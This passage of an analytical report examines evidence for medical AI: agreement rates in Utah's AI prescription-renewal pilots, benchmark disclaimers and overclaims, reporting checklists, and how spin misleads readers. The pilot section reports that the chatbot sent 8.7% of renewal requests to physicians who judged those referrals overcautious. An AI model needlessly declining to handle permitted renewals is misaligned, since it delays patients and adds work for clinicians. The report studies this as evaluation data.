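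The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) includes Doctronic's proposal, which cites a study of 500 remote urgent-care visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the visits, and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these figures impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

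Like a graph benchmark, the study measured agreement with a reference label, but its label was a clinician's decision. It also tested urgent care, which mostly deals with new complaints, whereas a prescription renewal depends on whether a drug the patient already takes is still suitable. IMDRF accepts data from a different use only if the manufacturer can justify the extrapolation. The 99.2% agreement on plans is also hard to interpret. If the diagnoses differed in 19% of cases, either many of the differing diagnoses call for the same treatment or "aligned" was a loose standard.

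In the pilot's first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who considered this appropriate 69% of the time. Out of every 100 requests, that makes:

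| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 (wanted more information) |
| Chatbot passed the case to a physician | 19.3 | 8.7 (thought this overcautious) |

Overall agreement was therefore about 85%. The overcautious referrals (8.7%) take extra time. The other disagreements (6.5%) matter more for safety, because a chatbot working alone would have renewed those prescriptions without the laboratory result or other information that the physician wanted.

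In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, mainly because a physician was still checking every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good defence of the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the later phases, when physicians review renewals afterwards and eventually review only a sample.

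The American College of Physicians (2026) objected more generally in June that agreement rates do not, "standing alone", establish that the tool is safe for independent use. It asked for independent evidence on whether the tool misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or treats some groups of patients worse than others.

Agreement can also be high because the physician and the chatbot are missing the same fact. The physicians judged each renewal from the information the chatbot had gathered, so if it failed to ask about something important, both could be wrong. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a related criticism that the chatbot, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug.

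Utah also requires Doctronic to rate the medical risk of each disagreement. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no disagreement rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" and no serious safety incidents. It also reported that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users try to manipulate the system, and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

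The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the rules, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of only 1.3 for each of the 192 drugs. Now it needs 250 for each group of medications. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can cause fatal ones in people who have had a heart attack.

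A second renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, covers psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of both thresholds. The AI must also hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania or pregnancy.

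### New prescriptions at Nolla Health

The Nolla Health pilot, which began in October 2026, goes beyond renewals. Its AI diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The state's general description of such pilots differs slightly, with two independent physicians approving each prescription at first and monthly audits of at least 10% in the last stage.

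The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, which reduces the harm a mistake could do. Rules called hard stops make mistakes less likely by blocking the AI or passing the case to a person, for example if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or has a known contraindication. To leave the first stage, a pilot needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops.

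The rule on hard stops is better suited to a safety argument than the agreement rate, because it counts one dangerous kind of error separately. But 100 patients are too few to test it. If 5% of patients should trigger a hard stop, the first 100 will include about five of them, and a system that misses 45% of hard stops would have a 5% chance of catching all five. With 500 patients, or about 25 such cases, a perfect record would still be compatible with a miss rate of 11%. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 cases with no misses, or 6,000 patients.

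Before the first real patient arrives, researchers can write 300 invented cases that should each trigger a hard stop, and check that the system catches them. This would be analytical validation of one control in the hazard log, but only the pilot can show how often real patients fail to mention a pregnancy.

### Where regulators stand

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is generally less willing to test an AI tool when the harm from a wrong answer would be more serious and harder to undo. Its pilots have so far excluded controlled substances, emergency care and patients in unstable condition. In pilots like Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm from the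 AI's output and states that the agreement does not endorse the technology.

These agreements relax only state rules, so the FDA keeps its authority over medical software. US law defines a medical device by its intended purpose, whether or not it uses generative AI. Since 2016, the law has exempted some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption.

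According to the trade guide *SaMD Clinical Evaluation* (Chen, 2026), the FDA published IMDRF's three-part guidance as its own but withdrew it in January 2026. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, so the withdrawal did not change the law. IMDRF still uses similar categories, and its draft on laboratory tests (IMDRF, 2026) defines analytical performance as a separate property of a test.

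## How benchmark authors should state what a result does not show

Regulators can require more evidence before a company sells medical software, but nobody has to approve a benchmark paper before a hospital or a journalist quotes its scores. The main safeguard against misreading those scores is therefore the paper's own description of them. Most medical benchmark papers include a disclaimer. How much it helps depends on where it appears, how specific it is, and whether the rest of the paper is consistent with it.

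### How MHGraphBench limits its claim

Liu and colleagues return to the limits of their benchmark throughout the paper, in different words each time.

| Part of the paper | What the authors rule out |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Reading the scores as a direct assessment of real-world clinical safety |
| Introduction | Direct evaluation of clinical decisions, clinical reasoning or safety |
| Conclusion | The same as in the abstract, in nearly the same words |
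| Limitations | Treating the labels as clinical truth, or a missing link as proof that a claim is false |
| Ethics statement | Treating the results as evidence of clinical validity, safety or readiness for deployment |

The paper rightly puts a limit in the abstract, since many readers get no further. It also rightly describes limits specific to this benchmark, such as the warning about missing links, which would make no sense in a paper about exam questions. The limitations section states that no expert checked a sample of the questions, the false statements or the added evidence.

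The wording is inconsistent, though. The abstract says only that the scores are not a "direct assessment" of safety, which leaves room for an indirect one, but the ethics statement says they are not evidence of safety at all. The abstract is more accurate, because a score is weak evidence about safety.

Liu and colleagues also don't quantify the limitations they state. They warn about missing links but don't count the labels that depend on them. Judging by the benchmark's design, these include the labels for half of the 4,000 fact-checking questions, about half of the 2,400 two-hop verification questions and probably at least 790 of the relation-prediction questions. That is roughly 4,000 of the 14,288 questions, or 28%, before counting any two-hop selection questions. They also warn that the labels may lag behind current evidence but give no version or download date for PrimeKG, so a reader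 can't tell how far behind the labels might be.

### "Clinically salient" and "safety-sensitive"

Other phrases in the same paper suggest more than its disclaimer supports. Liu and colleagues use "clinically salient" at least eight times, mostly to describe the relations and judgments they test. The relations they describe this way include links between diseases and proteins, which a prescriber would rarely need.

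They also call contraindication "one of the most safety-sensitive boundaries in mental-health pharmacotherapy". This is a fair statement about medicine, but they make it when commenting on the models' average score of 35.8% for that relation, so readers will naturally conclude that the models would prescribe dangerously. The models didn't prescribe anything, and the average is close to what guessing might produce. In the conclusion, Liu and colleagues add that broad biomedical competence doesn't guarantee "reliable structured judgment in mental-health settings", but they didn't test the models in such a setting.

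None of this contradicts the disclaimer. A test can cover a subject that matters for safety without measuring safety, and authors have to explain why they chose their subject. But the adjectives appear next to the results, while the disclaimer is mostly elsewhere. Authors can fix this by naming what the test counted. "Drug–disease relations" could replace "clinically salient relations" in most places, and "contraindications had the lowest average agreement" states the finding without implying anything about patients.

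### LG-Bench and a review that outran its data

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues describe LG-Bench as a diagnostic tool, not "a direct guarantee of reliable real-world biomedical deployment", and advise against using scores as the sole basis for high-stakes biomedical decisions. They don't include these limits in the abstract or conclusion, but in the paper's opening paragraph they write that researchers rely on evaluation to guarantee safe deployment, among other things.

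This disclaimer is weaker than MHGraphBench's because it rejects only claims that few people would make. No set of questions guarantees anything about deployment, and a hospital could base its decision almost entirely on the score while still following the advice not to use it as the "sole basis".

The description of the questions is a clearer overstatement. In the introduction, Sun and colleagues refer to over 10,000 "expert-reviewed" questions, but experts checked only 4,153. They kept 3,756, which is 37% of the final 10,200. Only the committee of language models checked the other 6,444. The experts checked the questions that the committee had flagged plus a random sample of the rest. The rejection rate in the random sample would have given a good estimate of how many unsuitable questions remain, but the appendix doesn't report it separately.

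A paper can also overstate the case for caution. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* reviews 39 medical benchmarks. Its abstract calls the review the first comprehensive analysis to quantify the gap between knowledge and practice, and concludes that autonomous deployment "is not currently justifiable". That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on comparing scores from different kinds of tests. The abstract's confidence intervals, such as 42.9% to 48.8% for one diagnostic benchmark, make the comparison look more exact than it is because they cover only the sampling error within each test.

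Alaa and colleagues argue that bold claims about medical language models, such as that they encode clinical knowledge or reason like a physician, usually rest on competitive benchmarks. They propose that each benchmark come with explicit claims, which hospitals would test against their own data.

### What the existing norms require

The oldest widely used format for documenting a dataset is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It lists questions about how the dataset was created, what errors it contains and who maintains it. One question is whether there are tasks for which people should not use the dataset, and readers of a medical benchmark need to know the answer.

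*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to benchmarks, with standard fields for a benchmark's objectives, methods, data sources and limitations. In user studies with people who create and use benchmarks, the cards made it easier to choose a suitable one. A website that lists scores can also link to a card more easily than to a limitations section.

Other researchers have written checklists for the whole life of a benchmark. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 best practices for AI benchmarks in general, with a shorter checklist for minimum quality. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents MedCheck, a set of 46 criteria for medical benchmarks. Authors should state where the data came from, validate the reference answers, plan for updates and discuss limitations and risks openly. One MedCheck criterion is whether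 scores correlate with clinical performance, so authors without such data score poorly on it even if they report their work well.

The most useful checklist for scope comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. (Andrew Bean also led the Oxford trial of chatbots with members of the public.) It has eight parts, starting with a precise definition of what the benchmark measures and an acknowledgement of what it leaves out. If people disagree about the definition, authors can say what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every skipped item. Some of their items, applied to MHGraphBench, give a mixed result:

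| Item | MHGraphBench |
|---|---|
| State which aspects the test leaves out | Yes |
| Assess the effect of the answer format | Discussed, but not measured |
| Verify automatically generated questions | No expert check |
| Test for contamination | No test reported |
| Report uncertainty for the main scores | No |
| Analyse common failures | By relation and disease, but not by which wrong answer the model chose |
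| Discuss limitations | Yes |

Liu and colleagues do well on the items that can be met through writing alone. Most of the items they miss require further work, which a frank limitations section can't replace.

TRIPOD-LLM is a 2025 reporting guideline for healthcare studies that use language models. Its 19 main items run from the title to the discussion and include the study's limitations. It standardises what researchers report, but a study can follow it fully and still support only a narrow conclusion.

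Conferences have firmer rules. The main conferences in computational linguistics require a section headed "Limitations" and can reject a paper without review if it has none. The section doesn't count towards the page limit, so authors don't have to cut results to make room. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that asks whether they discuss limitations and whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's actual scope. The second question is harder to answer with a standard paragraph. Anyone answering it honestly for LG-Bench would have noticed that "expert-reviewed" in the introduction overstates the paper's scope.

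Government guidance is newer and mostly concerns how to run a test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST states that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and presents them as particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study the reliability of AI agents argued that accuracy alone is not a sufficient objective. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, published best practices in July but excluded the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow them fully and still describe a score as proof of safety.

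### How often authors comply

Three audits give a rough idea of how often benchmark authors follow such advice.

| Audit | Benchmarks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 56 medical | 11% discuss limitations thoroughly, 71% briefly and 18% not at all |
| Chen and colleagues | The same | One has any data on whether scores track clinical performance |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 general | 53% give evidence that the benchmark measures what it should |
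| Bean and colleagues | The same | 16% report uncertainty or use statistical tests to compare models |
| Reuel and colleagues | 24 general | Most report no statistical significance and are hard to replicate |

Of the 56 medical benchmarks, 6 include a thorough discussion of limitations. Forty mention limitations only briefly, so the most common problem is vagueness. About half give theoretical reasons why scores should track clinical performance, but no data.

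These percentages are approximate. For MedCheck, a language model drafted the scores and three researchers corrected them, and some of the published figures are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues report in the main text that 88% of the benchmarks fail to address contamination, but the appendix figures add up to 93% (45% don't mention it, and 48% look for it but don't deal with what they find). Bean and colleagues had two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and the reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The Bean sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Even so, an error of ten percentage points in any of these figures would not change the overall conclusion much.

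Chen and colleagues, who wrote the MedCheck checklist, also overclaimed when they tested it. For each of three benchmarks, they measured how closely three models' results matched the same models' results on 100 published clinical cases. The match was closer for benchmarks with higher MedCheck scores, and they concluded that such benchmarks are "significantly more effective" at capturing abilities that transfer to real clinical scenarios. But the p-value was 0.144, which means that if MedCheck scores were unrelated to the match, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about 14% of the time. The usual limit for significance is 5%. In a similar analysis of safety, they reported a perfect rank correlation with a p-value of 0.000. Three items fall into the expected order by chance one time in six, so no test on three benchmarks could justify that p-value. They did describe the safety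 analysis as exploratory and too small for firm conclusions.

### A scope statement, part by part

A report's scope statement tells readers what a result covers and what it doesn't. The norms above suggest most of its contents. For a benchmark made from a knowledge graph, eight parts seem enough and would fit on one page. The right-hand column shows what Liu and colleagues could have written.

| Part | Example for MHGraphBench |
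|---|---|
| What the test measured | Agreement with reference labels on multiple-choice questions, each answered with one letter |
| Source and version | 4,621 triples from PrimeKG, with drug data most likely downloaded in June 2021 |
| Sample | 14,288 questions that a program generated around 42 psychiatric diseases, not a sample of questions from clinics |
| Label checks | No clinician checked any label, and at least about 28% of the labels rest on a missing link |
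| Errors by severity | No severity ratings; the best model matched 43.6% of the labels for contraindications |
| Uses that the score supports | Comparing how well models reproduce this graph in this format, and finding drug–disease pairs to investigate |
| Uses that it doesn't support | Choosing treatment, estimating rates of harm, or approving a model for use with patients |
| Study needed for the next claim | An expert check of the labels, then a test of the same facts in descriptions of patients |

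The version matters because two groups can both say they used PrimeKG but have different answer keys, one from the 2021 data and one rebuilt from current sources. Reporting the download date and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would identify the answer key used.

Ideally, the entry on severity should include a count of the worst errors, which for MHGraphBench are cases where a model labeled a contraindicated drug "indicated". The count would need only one table row. The 43.6% figure also needs a note that it probably mixes different types of question.

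Authors often leave out the supported uses, perhaps because listing them feels like advertising. But a statement that lists only unsupported uses is hard to apply. A developer who reads that the benchmark "does not evaluate clinical safety" still doesn't know whether to look at the results. Authors can give the developer a use for them by adding that wrong answers about contraindications are worth entering in a hazard log.

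The last part describes the further evidence a stronger claim would need. Suppose benchmark authors want to claim that models that match a contraindication label would also avoid the drug for a real patient. Psychiatrists would first need to confirm a set of labels. The authors could then write 200 patient descriptions, each with one confirmed contraindication among the details, and ask each model an open question about treatment. With 200 cases, the margin of error would be at most about seven percentage points. The result would support a claim about written cases, but not about real patients, which would require the clinical studies that regulators expect.

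Benchmark authors should state a result's limits at several lengths, because a full page doesn't help a reader who sees only the score. They should include a sentence in the abstract and a line in each results table on what counts as a correct answer. The rest can go in a benchmark card.

### Rewriting one sentence

The following sentence is invented, but it resembles many in company announcements:

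> GPT-5.2 can tell which psychiatric drugs are safe for patients in 59% of cases.

The figure comes from MHGraphBench's relation-prediction questions, where GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 58.63%. The rest of the sentence is mostly wrong. The model chose one of four relations, and its answer counted as right if it matched the graph. It didn't judge whether drugs were safe, and there were no patients. "Cases" suggests people with medical histories, but each question names only a drug and a disease. The sentence also gives readers nothing to compare the score with, so they will compare 59% with zero.

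The score is 958 right answers out of 1,634. Treating the questions as independent, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.586 \times 0.414}{1634}} \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 percentage points, which gives a range of 56% to 61%. (The same drugs and diseases recur, so the true range is somewhat wider.) A more accurate version would be:

> GPT-5.2 matched the answer key on 59% (95% confidence interval 56% to 61%) of 1,634 questions about whether a drug is approved for a psychiatric disorder, used off-label for it, contraindicated in it or not linked to it. The key comes from a public database whose drug data probably date from 2021, and no clinician checked it for this test. Always answering "not linked" would probably have scored at least 48%. The questions described no patients, so the result does not show how often the model would give safe advice.

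This is about six times as long, which is too long for a newspaper headline. A headline needs only the main correction, such as "AI model agrees with drug database on 59% of psychiatry questions". That is shorter than the original sentence and makes a much weaker claim. The original version may be more common because it is more interesting.

### Do disclaimers work?

One objection is that a required disclaimer soon becomes boilerplate. The audit of medical benchmarks supports this, since most of the 56 mention limitations briefly and few discuss them further. A rule requiring a limitations section in every paper can't ensure that the section is informative.

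Reviewers can quickly check whether a stated limitation is boilerplate by asking whether the sentence could appear unchanged in a different paper. Sun and colleagues' advice not to rely solely on benchmark scores would fit any medical benchmark. Liu and colleagues' warning about missing links would fit only a benchmark built from a graph, and adding the 28% figure would make it specific to theirs.

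A more serious objection is that disclaimers don't change what readers believe. Medical researchers have studied spin, meaning wording that makes a result look better than the data justify. In 2010, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 reports of randomised trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and found spin in 18% of the titles and in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts.

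Spin also affects experts. In a 2014 trial, Boutron's group had 300 clinicians each read one abstract of a cancer trial with a non-significant main result. Half got the original, which contained spin, and half got a version the researchers had rewritten to remove it. Those who read the original rated the treatment as more beneficial, by an average of 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect is modest, but these were experienced readers and both versions reported the same data.

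Adding a caveat seems to do less than removing the spin. The same group ran another trial in 2014, in which researchers read abstracts of systematic reviews with or without a short limitations section. The section did not significantly change their confidence in the results. These trials concerned treatments, and nobody seems to have repeated them with AI benchmarks. If their findings apply to benchmarks too, getting the main claim right matters most. "GPT-5.2 knows which drugs are safe", followed by a caveat, would probably mislead more readers than "GPT-5.2 matched a database on 59% of questions" with no caveat.

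By that standard, MHGraphBench's abstract is good but not ideal. Its last sentence limits the claim well, but its first sentence is about how reliably models apply knowledge to "clinically salient structured judgments", and a reader who stops there forms an impression without seeing the limit.

### Caution can mislead too

A third objection is that this caution could hide real ability. Low scores do need as much care as high ones, because some, such as one open model's 6.55% on entity typing, probably reflect the answer format as well as the model's knowledge.

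Leaving out a human comparison has a similar effect. Bean and colleagues found such a comparison in only 32% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and MHGraphBench has none. Psychiatrists might not do much better than 59% on the same questions, although that sounds like a poor result to most readers.

Understating a model's ability can also harm patients. A clinic that reads "current models can't be trusted with contraindications" may turn down a tool that would have caught some of its doctors' mistakes. In Nairobi, clinicians who had an assistant based on GPT-4o made better treatment plans, although the same model matched only 41.8% of MHGraphBench's contraindication labels.

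Authors can answer this objection by holding both kinds of claim to the same standard. They should state the strongest conclusion their data support as plainly as they state the limits. For MHGraphBench, one such conclusion is that the leading GPT models reproduce this graph's drug–disease relations much better than the small open models do, at least in this format. That conclusion needs no caveat about clinical safety because it concerns only agreement with the graph. Authors should be equally careful about claiming that "models fail at X", which requires evidence that the labels were right and that the models understood the task.

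### Who is responsible for what

Benchmark authors should write the scope statement because they alone know how they built the questions. They should keep it consistent from the abstract to the appendix and publish the counts that others need to check it. They can't foresee every misuse and shouldn't have to list them all, but a precise account of what the test measured lets other people work out whether the test covers a new use.

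Reviewers see the paper while the authors can still change it. They can compare each claim in the abstract with the table that supports it, and ask for a number wherever the limitations section has only "may" or "could". If the authors have completed a checklist, reviewers can start with the skipped items. Reviewers could also refuse to accept a limitation that the authors could easily have fixed, such as not having an expert check a sample of 100 questions.

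Developers who quote a score are using it outside its original setting, so they should state the benchmark version, the number of questions and what counted as a right answer, and link to the benchmark's scope statement. Leaderboards and companies' own model descriptions often omit these details. Developers also have to show that the score is relevant to their product. For example, Doctronic cited urgent-care figures in its proposal to renew prescriptions, so it needed to show that those figures were relevant to prescription renewal.

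Journalists are often blamed for exaggeration that began in a press release. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues in Cardiff compared 462 press releases about health research from British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. About 40% of the press releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper did. When a press release exaggerated in this way, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it didn't. There was little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage.

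A journalist can catch many problems by asking who decided which answers were right and what score a model would get by guessing. News reports can also carry caveats when the source supplies them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a trade-press report on a new government testing programme, includes NIST's warning against reading too much into the early results.
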